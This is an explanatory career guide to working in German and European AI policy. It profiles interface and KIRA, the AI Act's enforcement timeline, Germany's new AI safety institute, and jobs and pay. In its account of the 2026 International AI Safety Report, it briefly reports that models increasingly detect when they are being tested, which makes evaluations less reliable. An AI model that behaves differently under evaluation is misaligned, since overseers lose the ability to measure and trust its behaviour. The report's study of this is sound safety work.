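# Berlin think tanks as a career route into German and European AI policy: interface, KIRA and Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik

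## Who makes AI policy in Berlin and Brussels, and whom they hire

AI policy is the work of writing, applying and criticising the rules that governments set for artificial intelligence. In Germany, some of this work happens in think tanks. Three Berlin think tanks employ people to work on AI, and each is a possible first employer for a German speaker who wants to enter the field. interface, called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024, covers technology policy in general. The KIRA Center for AI Risks and Impacts is a small organisation that focuses on the most capable models. Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) is a much larger institute that advises the federal government and parliament on foreign policy.

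The EU institutions in Brussels and Germany's parliament, ministries and agencies make and enforce the rules on AI. The three think tanks can do neither. Some of these public bodies also hire for AI work, so candidates could work there instead of at a think tank.

### What the AI Act leaves to whom

Most of the binding law on AI is European. The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. A system is what people use, such as the chatbot itself or a program that ranks job applicants.

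The European Commission alone supervises GPAI models, through its AI Office. Authorities in the member states supervise most AI systems, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, changed this division in July 2026. The AI Office now also has sole charge of systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while German authorities supervise a recruitment tool that a Stuttgart firm builds on OpenAI's model. National authorities remain responsible for some areas even when one company makes both the model and the system, including critical infrastructure, the courts, policing, and AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the Commission supervises can ask the AI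 Office to look into it, and the AI Office then has four months to answer whether it will act.

Germany's main authority is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, BNetzA), which also regulates networks such as telecoms and energy. It took on the role on 29 July 2026, when the German implementing law entered into force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for member states to name their authorities, so Germany was almost a year late. The agency now supervises AI in areas such as worker management, critical infrastructure and education (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also receives complaints and coordinates the other regulators. BaFin, the financial regulator, remains responsible for finance, and the media authorities of the federal states remain responsible for the media.

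The Act places its heaviest duties for models on a small group of companies, the providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Every GPAI provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

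The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the July 2025 Code of Practice spells out how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company some goodwill and a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not prove that the company complies. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

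Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require companies to answer questions, hand over documents and give it access to a model, including the source code, for evaluation. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, with the formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. It may not have enough staff to do much more than hold these dialogues. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and cited a report by Pour Demain, another think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff for GPAI supervision by 2030.

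The Omnibus left the GPAI dates alone. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning those whose failure or misuse could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The standards that companies would need were late, and so were the national authorities. These dates now hold:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers |
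| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the GPAI duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring or education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

For someone choosing a field at the end of 2026, enforcement against the makers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, is already in effect in Brussels, while the German authorities have another year before the first high-risk rules apply.

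### Germany's new AI safety institute

Germany has also founded an AI institute, DE-AISI, which has no enforcement role. The National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set it up to analyse what modern AI models can do and what risks they carry, as Die Zeit reported in *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Germany had endorsed the idea of such institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. KIRA had been campaigning for a German one and listed that aim under *AI Security Institute* (2026) in the Lobbyregister, the Bundestag's public register of those who seek to influence parliament or government.

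DE-AISI began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account, describes it as a virtual institution around a "nucleus" at two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the government's cybersecurity agency, covers security, and BNetzA covers safety. The government has said that a larger second phase will follow, but on 27 October 2026 it told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding (Bundestag, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI*, 2026).

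The institute's research agenda is also undecided. The Council's decision seems to have mainly concerned cybersecurity. Proposals in the German debate add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the loss of control over AI systems. Wählisch (2026) describes two positions in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a narrow research body for threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also study privacy, ethics and the use of AI in work, health care and policing. The choice would probably determine whom the institute needs. A laboratory for frontier models hires mostly engineers and security specialists, while the broader institute proposed by the DFKI researchers would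 have room for lawyers and social scientists.

The plan to give the institute no powers over companies is less disputed. The reasoning is that developers will show an unreleased model only to a body that cannot punish them for what it finds. Pralle and colleagues think the present arrangement undercuts this because BNetzA is a regulator, and a company might fear that anything it tells the institute in confidence will lead BNetzA to ask the Commission to open a case. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies. Wählisch worries instead that the institute could find a serious danger when nobody has settled which authority must act. Addressing one concern could make the other worse, and the government has not yet published an answer to either.

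### How a think tank gets a hearing

Think tanks have no vote on AI policy, so they have to get their analysis to the few people drafting a text while those people can still use it. They publish papers, but much of the rest of this work happens in closed briefings, where officials can ask questions they would not ask in public. Ministries and the Commission also run consultations and take written comments on drafts, and Bundestag committees hold hearings with outside experts. Occasionally outsiders take part in the drafting itself. KIRA did so for the Code of Practice, and interface has published papers on the Code and on the design of national authorities.

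An AI Office workshop shows how these channels reinforce one another. On 12 June 2026 the office invited experts to help it decide what qualifications and independence it should expect of outside evaluators, the organisations that test models for GPAI providers. Applicants had nine days to respond. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gave two grounds for selection. One was experience in evaluating models, which few think tanks have. The other was a record of "AI governance thought leadership" on the subject, such as prominent white papers. People who worked on the topic and had joined the office's network of evaluators at earlier workshops only had to mention their membership. So a paper can lead to an invitation, and attending one workshop makes it easier to get into the next. It is much harder to establish from outside whether the advice then changes the text.

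The institutes differ more in their funding than in their methods. Some, like SWP, get their money mainly from the federal budget, which is steady but binds them to federal pay rules, including the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Others, including interface and KIRA, depend mainly on private foundations. They can set their own salaries and start a programme quickly, but their grants are temporary and jobs tend to end when the grants do. Both kinds of funding raise questions about independence, since federally funded institutes advise the government that funds them and foundation-funded ones have to keep their donors interested.

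### Applying to the public bodies directly

The AI Office is the most active recruiter of the four bodies. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced about 40 openings during 2027 for contract agents to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. It was looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and the European Commission's *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026) set an application deadline of 8 September. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending partly on the EU's next long-term budget. A separate notice, the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), advertised a post for a lawyer in the unit for AI regulation and compliance, with a deadline in August.

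Unlike career officials, contract agents generally get fixed-term contracts, with a six-year limit across the EU institutions, according to the European Commission's *Policy Officer* (2026) notice for another department. The Omnibus recitals, however, call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise at the AI Office.

The EU's general staff rules normally require applicants to have the citizenship of a member state, thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory command of a second. Function group IV, the higher of the two grades in the call, also requires a completed degree of at least three years. Paralegals enter in group III, which has lower requirements. A German graduate with good English easily meets these requirements, but matching one of the advertised profiles is harder. *The AI Office is hiring*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes an earlier call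 that was only for technology specialists. The 2026 call is wider but still has no profile for policy analysis. Computer scientists and lawyers fit its profiles directly, while a political scientist would probably have to apply as an operations specialist and argue that they qualify.

In Berlin and Bonn, the route is through BSI and BNetzA. DE-AISI has no permanent legal form and no published staffing plan, so for now employees of these two agencies presumably do its work. Both agencies hire under German public-sector rules. Most posts require fluent German in practice, because it is the official language of the administration. Ordinary employees do not need a German passport, but tenured civil servants must as a rule be citizens of Germany or another EU state. Anyone who will handle classified material must pass a security check, and applicants to BSI should expect one.

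Pay follows the public-sector agreement, the TVöD. A post that requires a master's degree usually starts in grade E13. From May 2026 to March 2027, the first step of this grade pays €4,901.11 a month before tax, or roughly €58,800 a year without the annual bonus, and the second pays €5,279.32 a month (Stadt Ulm's *Aktuelle Entgelttabelle TVöD* is a city employer's copy, but the E13 rates are the same for federal staff). A newcomer with at least a year of relevant experience normally starts on the second step, so time at a think tank can raise starting pay by nearly €380 a month if the agency accepts it as relevant.

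This is a decent salary for a new graduate, but it may not be for the people DE-AISI says it wants. The digital minister has asked for "world-class experts", and Pralle and colleagues doubt that federal pay will attract them. Britain's AI Security Institute pays more than the rest of the civil service to attract such people. Pralle and colleagues propose turning DE-AISI into a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which may exceed federal pay where it has compelling reasons. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) asks for a similar exemption, and for access to classified material later. Either change would need legislation.

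Other Berlin institutes also hire for AI work. In August 2026, the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) was looking for a master's or doctoral student to research critical technologies, including AI governance and security, for 12 to 20 hours a week. Applicants needed excellent English and preferably good German.

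## interface: technology policy with AI as one programme

AI is one of interface's five programmes, alongside cybersecurity, online platforms, computer chips, and digital rights and surveillance. The think tank began in 2008, after the financial crisis, as Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which was meant to bring government, business, academia and civil society together to work on problems. It has concentrated on technology since 2015. It changed its name in 2024, when it set out to become a European think tank, and said its international community would find the new name easier to pronounce. Its headquarters are still in Berlin.

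interface argues on its *About us* page that governments lack the expertise to regulate technology well, partly because technologists can earn ten times as much in the private sector. Companies and industry groups with their own interests often supply the missing knowledge. interface wants to supply it instead, without taking money from the companies concerned.

In AI policy, interface's *AI Systems, Markets & Governance* describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers have to separate hype from real trends while they design rules that manage real risks and keep Europe competitive. To address this, interface wants one programme to combine technical assessment, market analysis and policy evaluation. If a company said that its model could do a programmer's job, a technical researcher would check whether good test scores carry over to real software projects, an economist would look at who is investing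 because of the claim, and a policy analyst would ask whether any rule should change.

### Who pays for it

In 2024 interface had an income of €1,856,207, according to its *Financial Transparency*. Charitable foundations provided 72 per cent, public bodies 19 per cent and companies about 1 per cent, and the rest came from fees and other income. interface limits company donations to 5 per cent of its total budget and generally refuses money from companies that its work directly affects. It also says that it does not fund individual projects with corporate money, but its list of funders includes €10,000 for cybersecurity policy from HiSolutions, an IT security consultancy, which appears to be an exception.

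The same page gives total expenses of €2,508,000 for 2024, which is too high. The costs listed below that figure add up to €2,311,899, and the comparison column in interface's latest annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, confirms the lower total. This is still about €456,000 more than the stated income, yet the accounts show a small surplus for that year. The mismatch is probably due to timing, since foundations often pay in advance and interface seems to record a grant as income only when it spends the money.

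interface's costs in 2025 were about €2.36 million, of which 73 per cent went on staff, and its surplus was €7,771. At the end of the year it had about €875,000 of its own capital, enough for a little over four months of spending.

Very little of the 2024 money was for AI alone. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung gave €32,000 for AI governance, which is less than one policy researcher's annual salary. interface could spend more than that on AI because the Hewlett Foundation, Luminate and others gave large unrestricted sums, and Stiftung Mercator supported several programmes, including AI. interface's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows that in 2025 the Carl Zeiss Stiftung gave between €260,000 and €270,000 for research on skilled workers in German and European AI. Mercator gave between €890,000 and €900,000, more than half of that year's donations,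 so losing it would hurt interface even though interface says it has deliberately diversified its funders.

### Three papers on the AI Act

In March 2025 the Code of Practice was in its third draft, and industry was fighting a proposal to have outsiders test GPAI models before release. Soder and Oueslati (2025) defended the proposal in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. Lisa Soder was then acting head of technical AI governance at interface, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, another think tank. They first argue that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. Testers have great freedom over the method, so a company can, in effect, choose its own tests and judge the results. EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices and machines, and the largest online platforms face an independent audit every year. Soder and Oueslati ask why AI models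 should be exempt when syringes and boilers need an outside assessment.

They also answer the complaint that such tests would slow innovation. In their view, Europe will gain more from building applications on existing models than from training the largest ones. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model usually has to accept the terms offered. Without an independent assessment, the start-up cannot judge the legal and reputational risks it carries. The cost of testing would be small for companies that spend millions or billions on training.

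Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment to be the default, with providers exempt only if they had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. The AI Office would accredit the assessors. Public grants and competitions would help build a market for them, and governments would consider expanding their own testing capacity.

The paper's argument about conflicts of interest is convincing, but two of its examples support it less than the paper suggests. It cites Enron and Wirecard to show why companies should not check themselves, yet outside auditors approved both companies' accounts for years. An outside assessor helps only if it is independent and competent, so the accreditation scheme is at least as important as the duty to hire an assessor. The final Code requires external evaluations only under specific circumstances, not by default as the paper proposed.

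That description of the final text comes from *From Code to Compliance*, interface's July 2025 guide to the Code (Soder and Prović, 2025). Soder and Prović explain that the EU needed such a document because detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date, while vague rules leave companies unsure what is required. The AI Act is deliberately broad, and the European standards bodies that would normally fill in the detail can take years. Thirteen experts instead led the drafting of the Code over eleven months, with input from more than 1,000 participants.

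Soder and Prović find that companies and governments had already accepted most of the Code's safety chapter in principle, for instance at the Seoul summit or in the G7. The Code adds templates, timelines and a link to a law with fines. They argue that whether these additions change anything depends on the AI Office, which needs enough experts to scrutinise well-resourced companies. They suggest that it hire from technology firms and research institutions, as Britain's institute has done. It also needs political support against pressure from the US government, and a regular procedure for updating the Code.

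They also see a problem with the scope of the strictest rules, which the drafters wanted to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. The Act's initial test is whether training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, and about 33 models exceeded that threshold. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap, since one provider can have several models. Their wider point, that computation is a crude proxy for risk, does not depend on the count.

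Ema Prović was a policy officer at the AI Office when the paper appeared, and the Commission had the right to review the text for accuracy and sensitive information. The paper discloses both facts. These ties probably make it a better guide to how the office reads the Code, but a less independent judgement of the office.

In the third paper, *Building a centralised national AI authority* (March 2026), interface fellow Jan Króliński counts how many of the 27 member states had named their authorities by early 2026. Nine had done so officially, ten had drafts or proposals, and eight had announced nothing. The count is now out of date, since Germany's law, for example, took effect in July. Of the 19 countries with a decision or a proposal, 17 divided supervision among several regulators, as many as 14 in France. Lithuania gave the whole task to its communications regulator, and Poland planned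 a new commission.

Króliński describes how the Polish plan changed as it went through the ministries. The digital ministry first proposed an independent body with its own office, 100 staff and about €105 million over ten years. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new agency. The digital ministry then settled for a 70-person unit within the ministry, with about €65 million. A later draft gave the ministry's director general control over the unit's personnel. The commission would still make the decisions and be legally independent of the ministry, but it would rely on the ministry for its staff and budget.

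His arguments for and against a single authority come partly from research on financial supervision. A single authority uses scarce specialists well and applies the law consistently, but it may know each sector less well. When Norway had the same examiners supervise banks and insurers, the loss of expertise outweighed the gain in consistency. The study is based on a bill that had not yet reached the Polish parliament, so it explains how ministries bargained over a regulator but cannot show how well the regulator works.

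### From model testing to start-ups and talent

In 2024 and the first half of 2025, much of interface's AI work was about the technical side of oversight. For interface's *Position Paper at ICML*, a leading machine-learning conference, Soder and colleagues at Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found that governments lacked the technical tools and expertise to do what they had announced. In 2025 she co-hosted a workshop at ICML on how to monitor what models can do and give external auditors reliable access. interface also advertised a student job in the programme, *Student assistant in AI Governance (m/f/d)*, which centred on general-purpose AI and EU policy.

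The programme looked different in 2026. interface's *Artificial Intelligence* describes two areas of work, "AI Systems, Markets & Governance" and the supply of AI talent in Europe. The talent researchers study where AI professionals come from, where they move and which policies might keep them. On average, 30 per cent of the EU's AI professionals are foreign nationals. The 2026 papers cover what AI start-ups in five markets need, how Polish start-ups can use publicly funded computing power, how employers can teach staff about AI, and how German start-ups and industry compete for talent.

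The two periods overlapped. interface was already hiring a student for "AI Governance Industrial Policy" in May 2025. That October, its newsletter *2025 Nr. 3* (Seeling, 2025) presented a study of Italy's AI workforce alongside *From Code to Compliance*, and still introduced Soder as an expert on "AI Assessment & Oversight". The talent research can also matter for frontier AI. The newsletter cites Siddhi Pal, one of the talent researchers, as saying that the AI Office struggles to hire because Europe has few AI experts and many of them choose better-paid work elsewhere.

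interface set three research priorities for 2026, and two of them still concern frontier AI:

- **AI capability assessment** examines claims about what frontier models can do in economically important work such as software development. It also asks whether current tests measure what governments need to know.
- **Governance translation** turns technical research on AI safety and evaluation into guidance for policymakers.

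The remaining priority is to map start-ups and investment in Europe and the United States. For this part of the programme, interface lists three publications: the two on start-ups and the Polish study. It is therefore unclear how much work it has done on the frontier priorities, and applicants interested in them may want to ask.

interface's entry in the German lobby register shows a similar pattern. It lists nine German laws or policies that interface wants to influence, on subjects including AI summaries in search engines, the energy use of large AI computing clusters, and training for workers with green and digital skills. None is about the duties of GPAI providers, and none of the five people named as lobbyists belongs to the AI programme. A German register would not cover work aimed at the Commission, which supervises those providers, so the gap is weaker evidence about interface's work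 in Brussels.

### The jobs and what they pay

In early 2026 interface advertised for a policy researcher in AI Systems, Markets & Governance. Working closely with the senior policy researcher, the new hire would collect and analyse data, help draft and check publications, organise workshops and briefings, and support fundraising. interface sought people from political economy, innovation economics, quantitative social science, applied statistics or computer science, and encouraged others with relevant experience to apply. It set no minimum degree or number of years, but asked for "demonstrated experience" at the intersection of AI technology, markets and policy. Applicants had to live in Germany but could work remotely from anywhere in the country.

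The salary was €45,600 to €52,800 a year for full-time work. The top of that range is about €6,000 below the starting salary for grade E13 in the federal public service. interface offered a two-year contract, with the possibility of a permanent one afterwards.

Students can also join interface as assistants. Candidates for *Student Assistant (m/f/d) "AI Workforce & Innovation" (Remote)*, which starts in November 2026, needed to be enrolled at a university, in any subject, ideally with one or two years of study left. The work includes literature reviews, briefings, survey design and fact-checking. The pay is €1,257 a month for 20 hours a week, or about €14.50 an hour. A student assistant in the chips programme gets €15.90 an hour, or roughly €1,378 a month for the same hours.

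| Post | Application deadline | Pay before tax | Contract | Languages required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy researcher, AI Systems, Markets & Governance | 8 March 2026 | €45,600–52,800 a year | Two years, permanent option | Fluent English, German at B2 (upper intermediate) |
| Student assistant, AI Workforce & Innovation | 27 September 2026 | €1,257 a month at 20 hours a week | Extendable to two years | English at C1 (advanced) |
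| Student assistant, Global Chip Dynamics | 15 November 2026 | €15.90 an hour | Six months, extendable to two years | English at C2 (near-native) |
| Policy researcher, Digital Public Sphere, Brussels | 22 November 2026 | €49,200–52,800 a year | Two years, permanent option | English at C1 |

Only the chips and Brussels posts were open in November 2026, so interface had no vacancy in AI. Of the four posts, only the AI policy researcher post required German. Speaking German gives applicants an advantage for that post but makes little formal difference for the other three.

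interface also has fellows, Króliński among them. It does not appear to run an open call for them or to publish how it chooses and pays them. It does say that when it looks for outside experts it values skills and independent thinking above seniority and academic rank. A would-be fellow would presumably have to approach the programme with a topic, or already know someone there.

### Who gets hired

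The people who hold these jobs were not beginners when they joined, which is a reason not to call the jobs entry-level. The policy researcher post looks junior because many of its duties support a senior colleague. James Besse now has the title that interface advertised. According to interface's *Dr. James Besse*, he has a doctorate in science, technology and innovation studies from Edinburgh and more than five years' experience of statistical modelling, and he worked as a data scientist at the research institute RAND Europe before joining interface.

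His senior colleague Nicole Lemke came from academic research. She led a study of AI governance networks at the University of Lausanne and was a visiting researcher at Berkeley. interface's *Nicole Lemke*, an earlier version of her biography, lists over four years of experience following AI policy while she was still finishing her doctorate. Króliński has no doctorate but had worked on policy at Google and in the Polish prime minister's office, where he coordinated part of Poland's work in the Council of the EU. interface's *Jan Króliński* also lists a master's in public policy from Oxford and a research affiliation there.

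Soder's background was less specialised. She had been a strategy consultant at the Boston Consulting Group and had led a health charity in Ethiopia, and her master's degree from the London School of Economics covered technology regulation and competition law. She seems to have entered AI policy through a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which interface's *Lisa Soder* lists among her earlier posts. At interface, she wrote on third-party testing and the Code, and rose to acting head of technical AI governance.

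She has since moved to the European AI Office as a policy officer, where she works on best practices for frontier AI developers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Lisa Soder*. She wrote about similar topics at interface and had already published with a member of the office. She had also been a research fellow at RAND and a visiting researcher at Stanford, so interface was one of several things in her favour.

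Sabrina Küspert took a similar path from the old Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, where she was a fellow. The Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert* describes her as a policy officer at the AI Office who earlier helped negotiate the AI Act for the Commission as a seconded expert. She too had been a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group, and a researcher at Oxford. These two cases show that the move is possible, but they can't show how often people from interface make it, because nobody publishes a list of those who tried.

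For the policy researcher post, the objection is largely right. interface may well hire a recent graduate with strong statistics and a good thesis on AI, and its advertisement leaves room for that, but the graduate would be competing with people like Besse. The student posts are open to beginners, though none of the five people's biographies mentions one, so it is uncertain how often they lead to a permanent job. Graduates cannot take them, and interface was not offering a traineeship to fill the time between a student post and a researcher post. Someone interested in interface should therefore apply a year or two before finishing their degree.

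## KIRA: a small think tank on the risks of advanced AI

KIRA works on a much narrower subject than interface. Its staff think that advanced AI could soon cause severe harm and that the German state has too few experts to judge the danger. Daniel Privitera founded and runs KIRA.

In its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, dated 30 June 2026, KIRA says it wants to help policymakers and the public understand modern AI, and to bring researchers, politicians, companies and civil society together. Its staff are blunter in their articles. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, Privitera and Leicht (2024) complained that other countries were quickly founding AI security bodies and recruiting top technical talent, while Germany showed far too little of this determination. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which Privitera edited, warns of cyber and biological attacks carried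 out with AI, and of humans losing control over AI systems.

If severe risks from advanced AI were decades away, ministries could build up expertise at their usual pace, and much of KIRA's programme would be premature.

### Money and size

KIRA is a gUG, a non-profit limited company that founders can set up with very little capital. It received between €170,000 and €180,000 in donations in 2025 (the register gives amounts in bands of €10,000). interface's costs that year were more than thirteen times that amount. The GTR Foundation gave KIRA between €110,000 and €120,000, about two thirds of the total. Reinhard Wiesemann gave between €30,000 and €40,000, and the Mercator foundation between €10,000 and €20,000. KIRA reported no public grant above €10,000.

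KIRA spent between €110,000 and €120,000 on lobbying. In 2025 it reported the equivalent of 2.25 full-time lobbying staff. Its whole staff may be larger, since this figure covers only lobbying, but its donations would not pay for many more people. The register lists Privitera, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht as KIRA's three lobbyists.

The figures also give a rough estimate of pay. If the whole lobbying budget went on salaries, a full-time post would have cost KIRA about €53,000. German employers pay social contributions of roughly a fifth on top of gross salary, so the gross salary would have been about €44,000 at most, slightly below the bottom of interface's range for a policy researcher. The estimate would be too low if another project paid for part of someone's time.

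### What KIRA has lobbied for

The oldest of the three aims KIRA lists in the register concerns the AI Act. The first draft of the law dealt with narrow AI, such as driver assistance. KIRA wanted it to cover general-purpose AI too, with binding duties to be transparent and to evaluate models. According to Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026), KIRA wanted these duties to apply to the companies that provide the models, not just those that use them.

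The register contains no detailed argument for this, but a good one is that a firm building on someone else's model cannot reliably remove a dangerous ability from it. If duties applied only to that firm, nobody able to fix the model would be required to do so.

EU negotiators agreed on a text with such duties in December 2023, and KIRA urged the German government to approve it. Approval was uncertain because a month earlier Germany, together with France and Italy, had argued for self-regulation of these models. Germany did approve the text, but the European Parliament and many other groups had also supported it, and KIRA's influence on the result is impossible to measure.

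KIRA's newest aim is to increase computing power for AI in Germany. In September 2025 it sent a 31-page study to several ministries, the Chancellery and members of the Bundestag as its contribution to a consultation on data centres. Based on estimates of future demand, KIRA proposed consolidating political responsibility, speeding up planning and permits, and better protecting data centres against attacks.

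### The campaign for a German institute

KIRA's remaining aim is for Germany to set up an AI security institute. Fox and Leicht (2025) made the full case for one in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, published in the trade newsletter Tagesspiegel Background on 17 March 2025, while the parties were negotiating a new coalition. KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy the same day.

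Fox and Leicht start from the view that the United States and China both expect AI to become central to the economy within a few years, and that both treat it as a military danger in a rival's hands. A report from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, had proposed a US-led coalition with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Germany therefore could not count on a part in joint cyber defence or in the economic use of the best models, or on the American and British institutes to pass on dangerous findings in time. Even a willing partner would want to know that somebody in the German government could assess the information and act on it.

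One could object that the EU already has the AI Office. Fox and Leicht answer that the office has no mandate for national security, and that companies will more easily trust a body that does not regulate them. They wanted a clear separation from BNetzA for the same reason. The institute would have at most three tasks:

- spotting new trends in AI early
- advising the government on AI and national security
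- technical research on threats that AI makes possible

The proposed body would be a company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, so that it could act quickly and hire top people on competitive terms. Its proposed budget is about €60 million a year, similar to Britain's. In the register, KIRA also asks for an exemption from the ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees and, later, access to classified material.

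The argument about trust seems stronger to me than the one about status. Fox and Leicht call Britain the third most important power in AI policy and partly credit its institute for this. But Britain was also home to Google DeepMind and had hosted the first AI safety summit, so an institute alone might not do as much for Germany.

Almost fifteen months after the article, the National Security Council decided to found DE-AISI. why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that the ministries for digital affairs and the interior set it up together. DE-AISI has no power over companies, as KIRA proposed, but it is not set up as a company, and it includes BNetzA, which Fox and Leicht wanted to keep separate. KIRA's register entry, updated three weeks after the decision, still contains the original demands.

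KIRA called for an institute early and wrote to the right offices, but others backed the idea too. German AI researchers had called for one in an open letter, which Fox and Leicht cite, and the government had endorsed the idea in Seoul. Events may have mattered more than any of this support. In the scenario *Europe 2031* (2026), Fox and his co-authors write that some European leaders had begun to revisit their scepticism about AI by mid-2026, when Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos proved capable enough to reshape cybersecurity. The Council's decision also seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. Unless someone involved explains what persuaded the Council, KIRA can be credited with arguing for an institute but not with bringing it about.

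### The Code and the International AI Safety Report

KIRA's people have probably had more influence through their work outside the organisation. Privitera was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, according to AIDAQ's speaker biography, *Daniel Privitera*. He therefore helped lead the drafting of that chapter, which applies to the makers of the most capable models. KIRA had earlier lobbied for binding duties on these companies, so he knew the subject well but was hardly neutral.

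He also helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain. It summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Privitera led the writing of the interim version, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, and of the first full edition, Bengio, Privitera and Fox (2025), *International AI Safety Report*. Others led the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fox was one of its four core writers, and Privitera advised Bengio during the planning.

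The writers send early drafts to specialists. A later draft goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from companies and civil society, including interface. The writers decide what to do with the comments. A KIRA researcher who takes part therefore has to deal with objections from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as from governments.

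The 2026 edition supports KIRA's view of the risks better than its view of the timing. Bengio and colleagues find that AI already causes documented harm, for instance through fraud and blackmail, and that other risks are uncertain but could be severe. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested. But the group thought it plausible in February that AI progress would slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

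### "Europe 2031"

*Europe 2031* is much less cautious. Fox wrote the scenario with a group of researchers, think-tankers and investors, who published it on 11 June 2026. They expect AI to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but within years. By their account, AI already writes most of the software at the leading labs and is beginning to run its own research. They think Europe's response is ten to a hundred times too small, and that Europe is wrongly trying to replace American technology with weaker European products when it should make itself indispensable to others.

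The story follows a Commission official and a European who founds a start-up in Silicon Valley. In 2027 a wave of ransomware hits organisations that have weaker defences because they switched to European AI providers. In 2029 the United States rations access to frontier AI by country, and American cloud companies halve the computing allocation for most of Europe. By 2031 Europe's only remaining leverage is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the AI industry needs to make its chips, and Washington demands control of it.

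To avoid this, the authors want huge investment in energy, chips and data centres, partly with American companies, and a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. They also propose more work on industrial robots, a positive vision of what AI could do for society, and Danish-style labour rules, which make it easier to dismiss workers but support and retrain them.

KIRA's people were closely involved in the scenario *Europe 2031*, though it is not a KIRA publication, since everyone contributed in a personal capacity. In its acknowledgements, *Europe 2031* thanks Privitera for feedback and credits Leicht with advice that "heavily shaped the final storyline".

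The scenario became the talk of Brussels technology circles, Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. The timing helped, because within two days of publication the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest Fable model, which in the scenario does not happen until 2029. Nicole Lemke of interface told Schaefer that people in the European policy debate had been too quick to dismiss competition at the frontier.

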